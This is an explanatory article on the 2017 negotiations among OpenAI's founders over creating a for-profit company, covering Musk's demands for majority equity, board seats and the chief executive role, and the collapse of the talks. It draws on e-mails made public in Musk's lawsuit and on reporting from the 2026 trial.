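# The 2017 negotiations over an OpenAI for-profit company and Elon Musk's demand for control

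## Why OpenAI's founders agreed to create a for-profit company

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. In the summer of 2017, four of its eleven co-founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, agreed that a charity could not pay for what they wanted to build and that they needed a for-profit company. They then bargained for about six weeks over who would own it, control its board and be chief executive. The talks collapsed on 20 September. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024. Most of what the four wrote to one another in 2017 is public because of that lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) published many of the e-mails itself, with some passages blacked out, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

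All four founders, including Musk, wanted a for-profit company and hardly argued over whether to create one. Their reasons are fairly easy to follow in the e-mails.

### The nonprofit, its people and its money

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes its certificate of incorporation, under which the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and none of its income or assets may ever go to a director, an officer or any other private person. It has no owners and no shares to sell.

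Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-chaired the board with Altman, who then worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In November 2015, Altman planned a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, plus two outsiders whom the board would elect. Sutskever had left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist. Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was its first chief technology officer.

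Musk also dealt with OpenAI through two go-betweens, Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall. Zilis was his liaison to OpenAI. Brockman texted accounts of meetings to her and asked her what Musk really wanted. She joined the nonprofit's board after Musk left it. Birchall managed Musk's wealth and handled his donations.

Sources disagree on how much of the money came from Musk. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, put the total at about $38 million in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Musk gave the same total on the witness stand, "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His own complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, gives more than $44 million: over $15 million in 2016,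 nearly $20 million in 2017 and the remainder by 2020. The two counts roughly match for the years after 2017, at a little under $10 million. The difference of about $6 million must therefore come from 2016 and 2017, for which the complaint gives about $35 million and the judge's numbers leave about $28 million. The lower total is more credible because Musk gave it under oath and a higher one would have helped his case.

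OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges at its launch, but according to its motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025), it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. Musk's $38 million was a little under 30 percent of that total, but he gave it early, and his share in 2017 was much larger. According to Brockman's notes from that November, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". Musk made his last quarterly payment in May 2017, as Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported in The Verge's live trial coverage, so OpenAI received no further instalments from him during the founders' negotiations.

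### Why compute became the constraint

Sutskever made the technical argument in an e-mail of 12 June 2017. He wrote that a big cluster of machines used to let a lab run more experiments at once but could not make any single large experiment go faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several research groups learned to run one experiment across hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips on which labs train neural networks. A lab could now run an experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

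OpenAI's own work needed more computing power. It was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight, and even the simplified one-on-one version took more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

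A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an e-mail titled "The business of building AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work.) He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their work during much longer runs and use a bigger model when runs are shorter. He concluded that the speed of the hardware limits what anyone can discover. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, while he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000.

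He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would take up to $12 million in capital spending and another $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and get exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a hardware startup. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially each year, but he thought less than $10 billion of it would ultimately be enough to build AGI. He wrote that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight run.

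A charity could have paid the coming year's bill, which was at most $18 million, since Musk alone had been giving at a rate of $20 million a year. But the $10 billion was about 75 times everything OpenAI raised in donations in five years. The case for a for-profit therefore rested on a forecast, and Sutskever did not explain in the published text how he reached it. If Brockman's notes from November are right, lack of money was not what limited OpenAI's progress at the time. He wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

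In the counterclaims it filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its early research had revealed that compute would cost billions of dollars a year. Sutskever's figure in 2017 was smaller, at under $10 billion for hardware in total. The phrase "billions per year" comes from an e-mail Musk wrote in December 2018.

### Why a charity could not raise it

Even the smaller sum looked out of reach for a nonprofit. People will invest far more than they will donate, because an investor gets a share of whatever the company comes to be worth, while a donor gets a tax deduction and perhaps some credit. OpenAI's certificate ruled out giving anyone such a share. This also made hiring harder, since Google could pay researchers in shares and OpenAI could not. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) gives both money and talent as reasons for the founders' decision.

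The best evidence that the founders were right to agree to a for-profit company comes from the months after the talks. By Brockman's account, Musk said in November 2017 that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had been meeting had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". He added that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay. In 2018 OpenAI set out to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's trial report *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). None of the founders could have known these results in July 2017. Musk's withdrawal surely made them worse, but at $50 million a year OpenAI would have needed 200 years to raise $10 billion.

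### From a stray remark to "the triggering event"

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form before OpenAI existed. On 20 November 2015, Altman described to him a Delaware nonprofit whose researchers would get a salary from the charity and stock from Y Combinator. Musk thought that mixture muddied their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", he wrote, referring to an ordinary American company with shareholders. He made the comment in passing and went along with the nonprofit less than three weeks later, so it was hardly a plan. He was more definite in 2016, when he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because it lowered the sense of urgency. Testifying ten years later, he called that speculation, Lopatto and Robertson reported.

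The subject came up again on 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's long e-mail. Brockman met Musk to discuss merging OpenAI with Cerebras, and that evening he texted Zilis that the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". Musk had said the nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Those words are Brockman's paraphrase, although OpenAI's counterclaims quote them as Musk's own. Brockman wrote them within hours of the meeting and sent them to someone who could have checked them with Musk. According to the same texts, Musk was still seeking donations and was about to ask somebody for one at Sun Valley, the Idaho resort where media and technology executives gather each summer.

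On 21 July Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was "Maybe another reason to change course". Taken alone, the remark could have been about secrecy or corporate form. Brockman proposed a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit in research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, whose date he left as two question marks. Musk did not object, and answered that he had "a tentative game plan" of his own and wanted to talk at the weekend.

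On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. The result could impress investors, and it came from the approach that Sutskever wanted to scale up. That evening Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, copying Zilis, and asked to meet or call the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI", he wrote. "This is the triggering event." He did not name the step, but given the exchange of 21 July, he almost certainly meant creating the for-profit company. Negotiations over its terms followed.

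### What kind of company

The founders still had to choose a legal form. A C corp issues shares, usually common stock for founders and staff and preferred stock for investors. Preferred shares often carry extra rights, such as the right to appoint directors. Issuing new shares to someone else reduces every existing owner's percentage, which is known as dilution. This structure makes it easy to raise money but doesn't tie the company to a mission. A public benefit corporation (PBC), which the founders called a "B-corp", can raise money by issuing the same kinds of shares, but its charter also binds it to a stated public purpose.

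They discussed the choice on a call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained notes of the call in the lawsuit and quoted a few words from them, and OpenAI published a longer excerpt in January 2026. Musk told the others that his top priority was to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", whether a B-corp, a C-corp "or something". He said it was "absolutely vital" that they keep the moral high ground. Sutskever mentioned the option of keeping the nonprofit and adding a C-corp, but he liked it less because a C-corp is "not beholden" to anything. He preferred a new entity whose own mission would be to reduce existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk agreed that this sounded better, and said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. He would not shut down the nonprofit, which he said "should still exist in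 some form". They agreed to keep the name OpenAI, and Musk promised to look into "the whole B-corp thing" the next day.

Musk quickly had Birchall set up a Delaware public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., registered on 15 September 2017. The name follows the pattern of SpaceX's official name, Space Exploration Technologies. The founders still had not settled who would own the company or sit on its board, but the registration shows that Musk had gone well beyond talking about a for-profit.

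Both sides have since cited the September call in their favour, but neither side's reading is quite accurate. Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, that phrase describes what OpenAI would become after the transition. The lawyers added the word "remain" and left out the half of the sentence about a B-corp or C-corp. Gonzalez Rogers repeated their version in her January order, at a stage when the rules required her to read the evidence in Musk's favour. At trial, Musk said he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", Bloomberg reported. In September 2017 he was asking how to do something very close to that, even if he meant to keep the nonprofit as well.

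OpenAI says that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Today a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation and owns a stake in it that OpenAI values at about $130 billion. But nobody in the published excerpt says that the nonprofit would control the new company or own any of it. OpenAI also credits Sutskever, not Musk, with tying the for-profit to the mission, though Musk had asked for something "essentially philanthropic" before Sutskever spoke. Both men liked the idea of a company bound to a mission by its own charter, which is a different safeguard from a charity that can overrule the company. In the same weeks, Musk was asking for initial control of the company himself, which left little room for a nonprofit to be in charge.

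## The bargaining over shares and board seats, August to mid-September 2017

Altman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk first asked for 90 percent of the company, which would have left 10 percent for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the staff. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and the 2017 messages that OpenAI published contain much lower figures. By mid-September Musk's proposed stake was down to 51.2 percent, and the founders were arguing mainly about board seats.

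### The August meeting

Brockman wanted the four founders to own equal shares. He and Sutskever proposed this to Musk at a late August meeting that Brockman later described to the jury. Musk had just given each of them a Tesla Model 3. According to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, Brockman saw the cars as an attempt to win them over while Musk and Altman competed for their support. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a present for Musk.

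They proposed equal shares and shared control. Musk sat quietly for several minutes and then, according to Brockman, said "I decline". He stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Musk grabbed the painting, asked when they would leave OpenAI, and said he would stop funding the nonprofit until they did. *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports Brockman's testimony that Zilis called him and Sutskever that night "to say it's not over".

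Brockman had a large personal stake in the lawsuit because Musk wanted the court to remove him from his job, and it is only his impression that Musk nearly hit him. But messages from the same weeks support the rest of his account. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an exchange from late August in which Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly donation and asked whether to keep holding it, and Musk said yes. OpenAI said in 2024 that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

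Brockman's interpretation of the cars is less convincing, because Musk had offered them in July, in the same e-mail thread as the article about China, before the founders started bargaining over terms.

### What Brockman and Sutskever would accept

Around the time of that meeting (it isn't clear which came first), Zilis met with Brockman and Sutskever and e-mailed Musk a summary of seven open questions. They were how much control Musk required, how long he would keep it, how much time he would spend on the company, what he would do with that time, whether his control should depend on his hours, how to split the equity, and how much money to raise. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, reprints the e-mail, which became public through *Musk v. Altman*.

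By the end of August, the two men were no longer really disputing that Musk could be in charge at the start, but they wanted a guarantee that his control would end. Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" for Musk if he worked five to ten hours a week, and would want him to have less control if he worked less. They asked for a way to overrule him in an extreme case where everyone else disagreed with him, perhaps including a broader board. Their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company had to be spread out after the first two to three years, even if all three of the others had gone by then.

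They were further apart on equity. Zilis wrote that Brockman was still "instinctually anchored on equal split". She disagreed with him but found him open to other ways of working it out. He pointed out that Sutskever had in a sense contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. Both men worried that the pool of shares for employees was too small. Zilis guessed that they would settle for stakes somewhat higher than a tenth of Musk's.

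The one-tenth figure allows a rough check on Altman's testimony. If each of the other three founders had been offered a tenth of Musk's stake, that stake could have been at most 77 percent, not 90, even with nothing for staff (author's arithmetic). Either Musk had already come down from 90 percent by late August, or Altman misremembered, or Zilis was using the tenth only as a yardstick and nobody had offered it.

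Brockman and Sutskever had in mind sums that were large compared with Musk's donations. They thought the data centre alone would cost $100 million, and Zilis estimated that a first fundraising round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

Musk answered her just after midnight on 28 August. "This is very annoying", he wrote. He told her to encourage them to "go start a company" and said he had had enough. The two sides were bargaining again a week later.

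### "Between 50-60", and a city on Mars

On the evening of 4 September, Brockman and Zilis texted about Musk's latest terms. Zilis wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent.

The online compilation swaps the two speakers and attributes that line to Brockman. The version OpenAI published attributes it to Zilis, which is almost certainly right, because the writer also mentioned "your overrule provision" to the other person, and that provision was Brockman and Sutskever's idea. Zilis was Musk's liaison, so the 50 to 60 percent figure comes from someone on his side of the talks.

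According to OpenAI, Musk said on one call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.2 percent stake would be worth that much once the company reached a valuation of about $156 billion, or a higher one if he had sold shares or been diluted (author's arithmetic). That was an enormous valuation for a lab with a few dozen staff. eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) now puts the company's value at more than $850 billion, at which a stake of under 10 percent would be worth $80 billion. If the recollection is accurate, it explains why Musk wanted a lot of shares, but it doesn't explain why he needed more than half of them and has no bearing on who should run the company.

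### The cap table

On 11 September Birchall emailed Musk a cap table, a list of how many shares each person would own and what percentage of the total. He called it a "more user friendly version" of the one that "Ilya and Greg are proposing". Musk would get 100 million shares, or 51.20 percent. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each get about 21.5 million, or 11.01 percent. The remaining shares, just under 16 percent, were for employees, and the table listed each early employee by name or nickname with a proposed amount.

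By Birchall's description, the version with a Musk majority came from Brockman and Sutskever. That is consistent with OpenAI's later statement that Musk "demanded majority equity", since he had set the range and they picked a number near the bottom of it. Although Brockman's equal split had been dropped, their terms had improved since August. Each would now hold more than a fifth of what Musk held, about double the ratio in Zilis's summary.

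Musk may not have accepted even this offer. The Verge reports that in September Brockman and Sutskever sent him a cap table for approval, with a note about what each founder could invest. Brockman wrote that he and Altman could invest far more than Sutskever, who could go above $2.5 million only by borrowing from one or both of them against stock he owned. "Guys, you are pushing too hard here", Musk replied. "I'm not ok with this." It is unclear whether he was responding to the 51.2 percent table or another draft, and the percentages were probably still under negotiation.

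### How quickly the majority would have gone

A stake of 51.2 percent is a thin majority. If 100 million shares were 51.2 percent of the company, there were about 195.3 million shares in all. Suppose the company then issued 4.7 million new shares and sold them to other people. The total would be 200 million and Musk would own exactly half. Those new shares would make up only about 2.3 percent of the enlarged company, so selling even slightly more than that would cost him his majority. If outside investors bought 10 percent, he would be down to about 46 percent, and at 20 percent he would have 41. (The arithmetic is the author's, and it assumes that Musk bought none of the new shares.)

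However, shares reserved for employees normally carry no votes until the company issues them. Without the staff pool, Musk would start with about 61 percent of the votes, and new investors would have to buy nearly 18 percent of the issued shares to bring him down to half. Founders who hoped to raise hundreds of millions of dollars could still expect to sell that much before long, unless Musk put up most of the money himself. Bloomberg reported that he told the jury he had meant his majority to dilute quickly as more investors joined, which is believable given these figures.

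But Musk's control would have come from board seats, not from a majority of shares. In an ordinary company, whoever holds most of the votes can elect the whole board, which hires the chief executive and makes the big decisions. The founders were discussing a board whose seats belonged to particular groups no matter how many shares each group had. Brockman noticed this on 4 September and asked Zilis, "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?" A majority would still have counted in a shareholder vote on a merger, for example. For most purposes, though, diluting Musk's shares would not have reduced his control, because he would have kept all his board seats.

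### Musk's board e-mail

When Brockman asked that question, he understood the proposal to mean that Musk would always have three seats or 25 percent of the seats, whichever was greater. Three seats would be a majority on a board of five, half of a board of six, and a minority on a board of seven. Zilis expected the board to reach at least seven "pretty quick". Brockman also asked whether a 50 percent vote on an even-sized board would mean that nothing happened.

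Sutskever then suggested a six-seat board, with three seats for Musk and one for each of the other three founders. If Musk's side and the others disagreed, they would tie.

Musk asked for four board seats in a late-night reply to Sutskever. OpenAI dates the e-mail to 12 September, but the header on its own copy has 12:40 a.m. on 13 September, probably because of time zones. Musk copied Brockman but not Altman, even though one of the seats was for Altman. In another text that month, to Zilis and others, Musk wrote about getting started on the B-corp he had promised Brockman and Sutskever, and ended with "Still no word from Sam Altman btw".

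Musk's plan had two fixed groups of directors. The first-round investors, who would hold preferred stock, would appoint four. Musk would supply most of the money in that round ("supermajority me"), so in practice he would choose all four. Common shareholders would elect the other three: Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, unless one of them left by choice or lost the confidence of a huge share of those shareholders. Although Musk did not expect to fill his four seats immediately, he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

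The change would come from adding directors. Musk wanted a board of about 12, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Each big new investor or ally would probably bring one director, and there would also be independent directors. All of them should understand technology deeply, know at least the basics of AI and have "strong & sensible morals". All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove any particular person.

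The table compares Musk's four seats with the earlier formula at different board sizes (author's arithmetic).

| Directors on the board | Three seats or 25%, whichever is greater | Four seats for Musk's round |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 4 (50%) |
| 9 | 3 (33%) | 4 (44%) |
| 12 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

The two arrangements are the same once the board has 16 directors, and Musk called 25 percent his "min comfort level". He also noted that the four founders' side would have only seven of the 16 votes, and that if everyone they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose". These remarks are hard to reconcile with a plan for permanent control. The arrangements differ most at the start. If Musk and the other three founders had three seats each, neither side could act without the other, but with four seats to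 their three, Musk could win every ordinary vote even if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all opposed him.

How long Musk kept his majority would depend on the rule about new directors, which required the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes. The three other founders had three votes, so they would also need at least three of Musk's four appointees, and any two of his appointees could block an expansion. With eight directors he would still have half the votes. The others could outvote him only with nine, so his side would have to approve two new directors before it could lose control. The same rule would have stopped the others from removing any of his appointees.

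The rule also protected Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, since any two of them could stop Musk from filling the board with friends. But if the two sides blocked each other's candidates, the board would keep its initial makeup, which favored Musk. In August, Brockman and Sutskever had asked for an ironclad guarantee that power would be spread out after two or three years. Musk set no date and promised only that things would change quickly, under a rule that let his side prevent the change. He might not have used the rule that way, but within days Brockman and Sutskever came to fear that he would.

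The e-mail was a rough proposal, though, rather than a contract. Musk wrote that he was "super tired", didn't want to overcomplicate things and thought the plan was "approx right". Some of it is ambiguous. He may have meant that a new investor was entitled to a seat and that the existing directors could reject only a particular person for it. That would be a weaker veto, although an unfilled seat would have no vote. Lawyers would have had to settle such points, but the talks ended first.

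Musk also thought the subject had little practical importance. In his experience good boards were reasonable, and there was "basically never a real hardcore battle" decided by one vote. If so, he had little need for a fourth seat. He ended by saying that he was impressed by the discussion and had "a really good feeling about this".

In its first public account, in March 2024, OpenAI said Musk had wanted "initial board control". By that December it was saying he had wanted "absolute control". The earlier wording is closer to what Musk wrote. Four seats out of seven would have let him win ordinary votes but not choose new directors on his own, and he said in the same e-mail that he expected to end up with a quarter of the board. Support for the later wording would have to come from the veto and from how he behaved in the rest of the negotiation.

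### Whether the main funder should be in charge

At trial, Musk defended the arrangement by telling the jury that he "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction" and was "also providing the vast majority of the capital", according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. The argument has some merit, because someone who puts up nearly all the money for a risky company has the most to lose if the others waste it, and Musk had no other protection once the money was spent. The other founders were willing to invest too, but Sutskever's few million dollars would have covered only a small part of a $100 million data centre.

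Musk's role as the main funder is a better argument for giving him control at the start than for the rule about directors. If he deserved control for that reason, he should have lost it when other people's money overtook his. He could have written that into the plan, for example by giving up a seat whenever his share of the capital fell below some level. Instead he tied the end of his control to a vote that his own appointees could block. He was also withholding his quarterly donation to the nonprofit while he negotiated, which made his funding less dependable and weakens the argument.

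Altman objected at trial that the proposed split undervalued the work of the other founders. Brockman had made a similar argument in August 2017, when he counted Sutskever's lost earnings at Google as a contribution worth millions. Musk testified that the others really wanted a for-profit in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible", Bloomberg reported. The cap table only modestly supports his claim. Brockman and Sutskever did bargain hard for shares, but they also asked for a bigger employee pool, which would have come partly out of their own stakes, and the table that Birchall attributed to them left Musk with more than half the shares.

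## The dispute over the chief executive and the collapse of the talks, September 2017

On 13 September 2017 Musk wrote that he had "a really good feeling" about the discussions, but he ended them a week later. By then Brockman and Sutskever had accepted that Musk would hold a majority of the shares, and they were close to accepting that he would have four board seats. But the founders had not settled who would be chief executive, and Brockman and Sutskever had begun to doubt that Musk would ever give up the control he was asking for.

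### Two candidates for chief executive

Musk told the others that he needed to be chief executive of the new company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in an e-mail to Musk that he wanted everyone to know he was in charge, although he had also said he hated being a chief executive and would much rather not be one. This is their paraphrase, but Musk could have corrected it.

Being chief executive would have added little to Musk's formal power, because as long as he chose four of the seven directors, he could have given the job to anyone he liked. But if he held the title, staff, recruits and investors would have known whom to listen to, which would have had some value in a company with four opinionated founders. Musk also knew how to build hardware, which Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis was their weak point. However, he was already running Tesla and SpaceX, and Zilis had thought in August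 that five to ten hours a week from him would satisfy them, which is very little for a chief executive. According to her notes in *OpenAI Email Archives*, they worried that if he spent too little time on the company, he would lack the context to make good decisions.

Altman also wanted to be chief executive, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported from the trial in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Brockman and Sutskever told him that they did not understand why the title was so important to him and that his "stated reasons have changed", but did not say what the reasons were. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo brought up the passage in court and suggested that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

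By 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever seem to have been ready to accept Musk's terms. They wrote the next day that they had been considering their "final commitment", and OpenAI has since acknowledged that it "came close to accepting Elon's terms". This fits Musk's testimony to the jury that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026).

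It is less clear how much Altman influenced their change of mind. He held out longer than they did, and they credited him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore the question. He also had a personal reason to resist, since Musk's terms would have denied him the job he wanted. But they told Musk and Altman that they had not raised their concerns with either of them, and they went on to question Altman's motives, which they are unlikely to have done if he had just won them over to his own candidacy. His example probably influenced them, but they did not propose him as chief executive instead.

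### How long Musk's control would have lasted

Musk said in 2017, and again at the trial, that he wanted control only at the start. "Initial control would make sense" for someone providing almost all the money, he told the jury. Altman agreed that Musk had given this assurance. But he testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying so, which frustrated the other founders, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

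Altman was a defendant, but the messages from 2017 support his account. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for an "ironclad agreement" in August, and Musk's board plan of 13 September gave no date. Even Zilis, Musk's liaison, did not know what he intended. On 4 September she texted Brockman that the real question was when the company would "transition to traditional board if in fact transitions". After such a change, Musk would have kept control only while he held a majority of the shareholders' votes.

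Musk's reported reasons for wanting control also make it hard to see when he would have given it up. OpenAI recalls him saying that he needed full control because he had been burned in the past by not having it. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that were not obvious to others but would "turn out to be correct", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Neither reason would have stopped applying after two or three years, and someone who believed these things would probably become more reluctant to give up control as the decisions became more important. But both accounts come from Musk's opponents in court, and he denied that he wanted total control indefinitely.

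The other founders also asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman called the answer "particularly hair-raising". He recalled Musk saying that he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI had given a similar account in January 2026, in which Musk talked about his children controlling AGI.

The answer was offhand, and Altman said only that it was "something like" what Musk told them, so it is poor evidence that Musk was planning to keep control in his family. But it was a fair description of what his proposal would have done. Unless the founders agreed otherwise, his heirs would have inherited his shares, which carried most of the power to appoint four directors under his board plan.

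### The "Honest Thoughts" e-mail

At 2:08 p.m. on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an e-mail titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. They wrote that they had realised the day before that they had made a mistake. They said they had several serious concerns but had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing both men as partners.

They worried mainly that the proposed structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, but they wrote that he had shown them in the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, they cited his insistence on being chief executive, a title he claimed to dislike. They feared that he would keep control as the company approached AGI, even if he did not currently intend to.

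That is a prediction about Musk's character, and their example is weak evidence for it, since plenty of people want to be visibly in charge of a company without wanting to rule the world. Brockman and Sutskever had a better argument, which held whatever Musk's character was. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared the fear, and pointed out that it was just as good a reason not to give Musk the chance to become a dictator, particularly when another structure could prevent that. Musk could not answer this by saying that he meant well, because he might later change his mind or someone else might take control of the company.

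They did not describe the other structure or repeat their August requests for a time limit and a way to overrule Musk, so he received an objection but no counteroffer.

Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. This was largely true in 2017, when OpenAI had a few dozen staff and would have struggled to convince anyone that it could build AGI without its chief scientist. They replied that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". By then it would own the computers, the code and the trained systems and could replace anyone who left, so their threat to quit would be weaker at the time when Musk's decisions mattered most.

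The deal would have weakened the threat further because it involved a non-solicit agreement, which would have barred a founder who left from recruiting colleagues away. Musk had also invited the founders to check his references with people who had worked closely with him, and OpenAI says one of those people mentioned that he tends to vilify those who quit his companies.

OpenAI's later history counts partly against their argument. In 2023 the board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he returned five days later after employees protested. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Even after ChatGPT's release, then, staff who were prepared to leave could force the board to back down. But that took employees across the company, whereas Musk was telling two founders that they could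 rely on their own resignations.

They raised a smaller concern about Cerebras, the chip startup they had thought of merging with. Sutskever suspected that if they decided to buy it, Musk would do so through Tesla, which has a duty to maximise returns for its own shareholders and might use the chips in ways that did OpenAI little good. Sutskever had written in July that exclusive access to the chips would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition", so the concern mattered more than they made it sound. Still, it was only a suspicion, and a for-profit OpenAI would also have had shareholders to satisfy.

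Brockman and Sutskever thought the nonprofit had succeeded because Altman was a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, a role they admitted they were much worse at. But they did not fully trust Altman. His answers had always turned out to be "deep and correct", but they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise, which here meant what he was after. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In 2023, Sutskever wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

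### Equity and Brockman's $1 billion

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized themselves, in the part of the e-mail that most helps Musk's case. They admitted that the idea of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. They had not pressed the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They said they were now happy to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves "easily firable", if that was what it took to work with Musk.

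Brockman was less high-minded in his private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained through the lawsuit. In an entry from that September, he wrote about getting "out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. His 11.01 percent stake in the cap table would have been worth that much once the company was worth about $9.1 billion, if he sold nothing and new shares did not dilute him (author's arithmetic).

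The entry is good evidence that Brockman cared about becoming rich, and it makes his offer to give up his equity sound less wholehearted. It does not show that he turned against the deal for the money. Musk was offering him a large stake in a company with a very wealthy backer. If the talks failed, Brockman would be left at a charity that could not give him shares. To make his billion without Musk, he would have needed a for-profit on other terms, and his notes show that he still wanted one in November. So he had financial motives both for getting away from Musk and for staying, and he had admitted in the e-mail to the motive for staying.

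### The replies

Musk answered at 2:17 p.m., nine minutes after Sutskever wrote. "Guys, I've had enough", he said. "This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would not fund it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise, he said, he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He ended with "Discussions are over."

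At 3:08 p.m. he added that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", because that was "no longer on the table". By that afternoon he had dropped the for-profit and wanted a promise about the nonprofit, so he was not threatening to withhold money to get his earlier terms.

Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" These times come from the court copies, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. In the version on OpenAI's website, all three replies carry the time 2:17 p.m. on 20 September, so Altman seems to answer at once, though he had the night to think about it. His enthusiasm is a little surprising, since he had introduced Musk to the idea of a B-corp, but a nonprofit suited him well enough because under it Musk would get neither a majority of the shares nor the title of chief executive.

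On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. Altman told Zilis the same day that he had lost a lot of trust in the two of them. He found their messages inconsistent and sometimes childish, and it bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed during the talks. He planned to step away for ten days to work out how much he could trust them and wanted to work with them. Brockman and Sutskever had written in "Honest Thoughts" that they might lose both Altman and Musk, and for a few days that looked quite possible.

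### When the donations stopped

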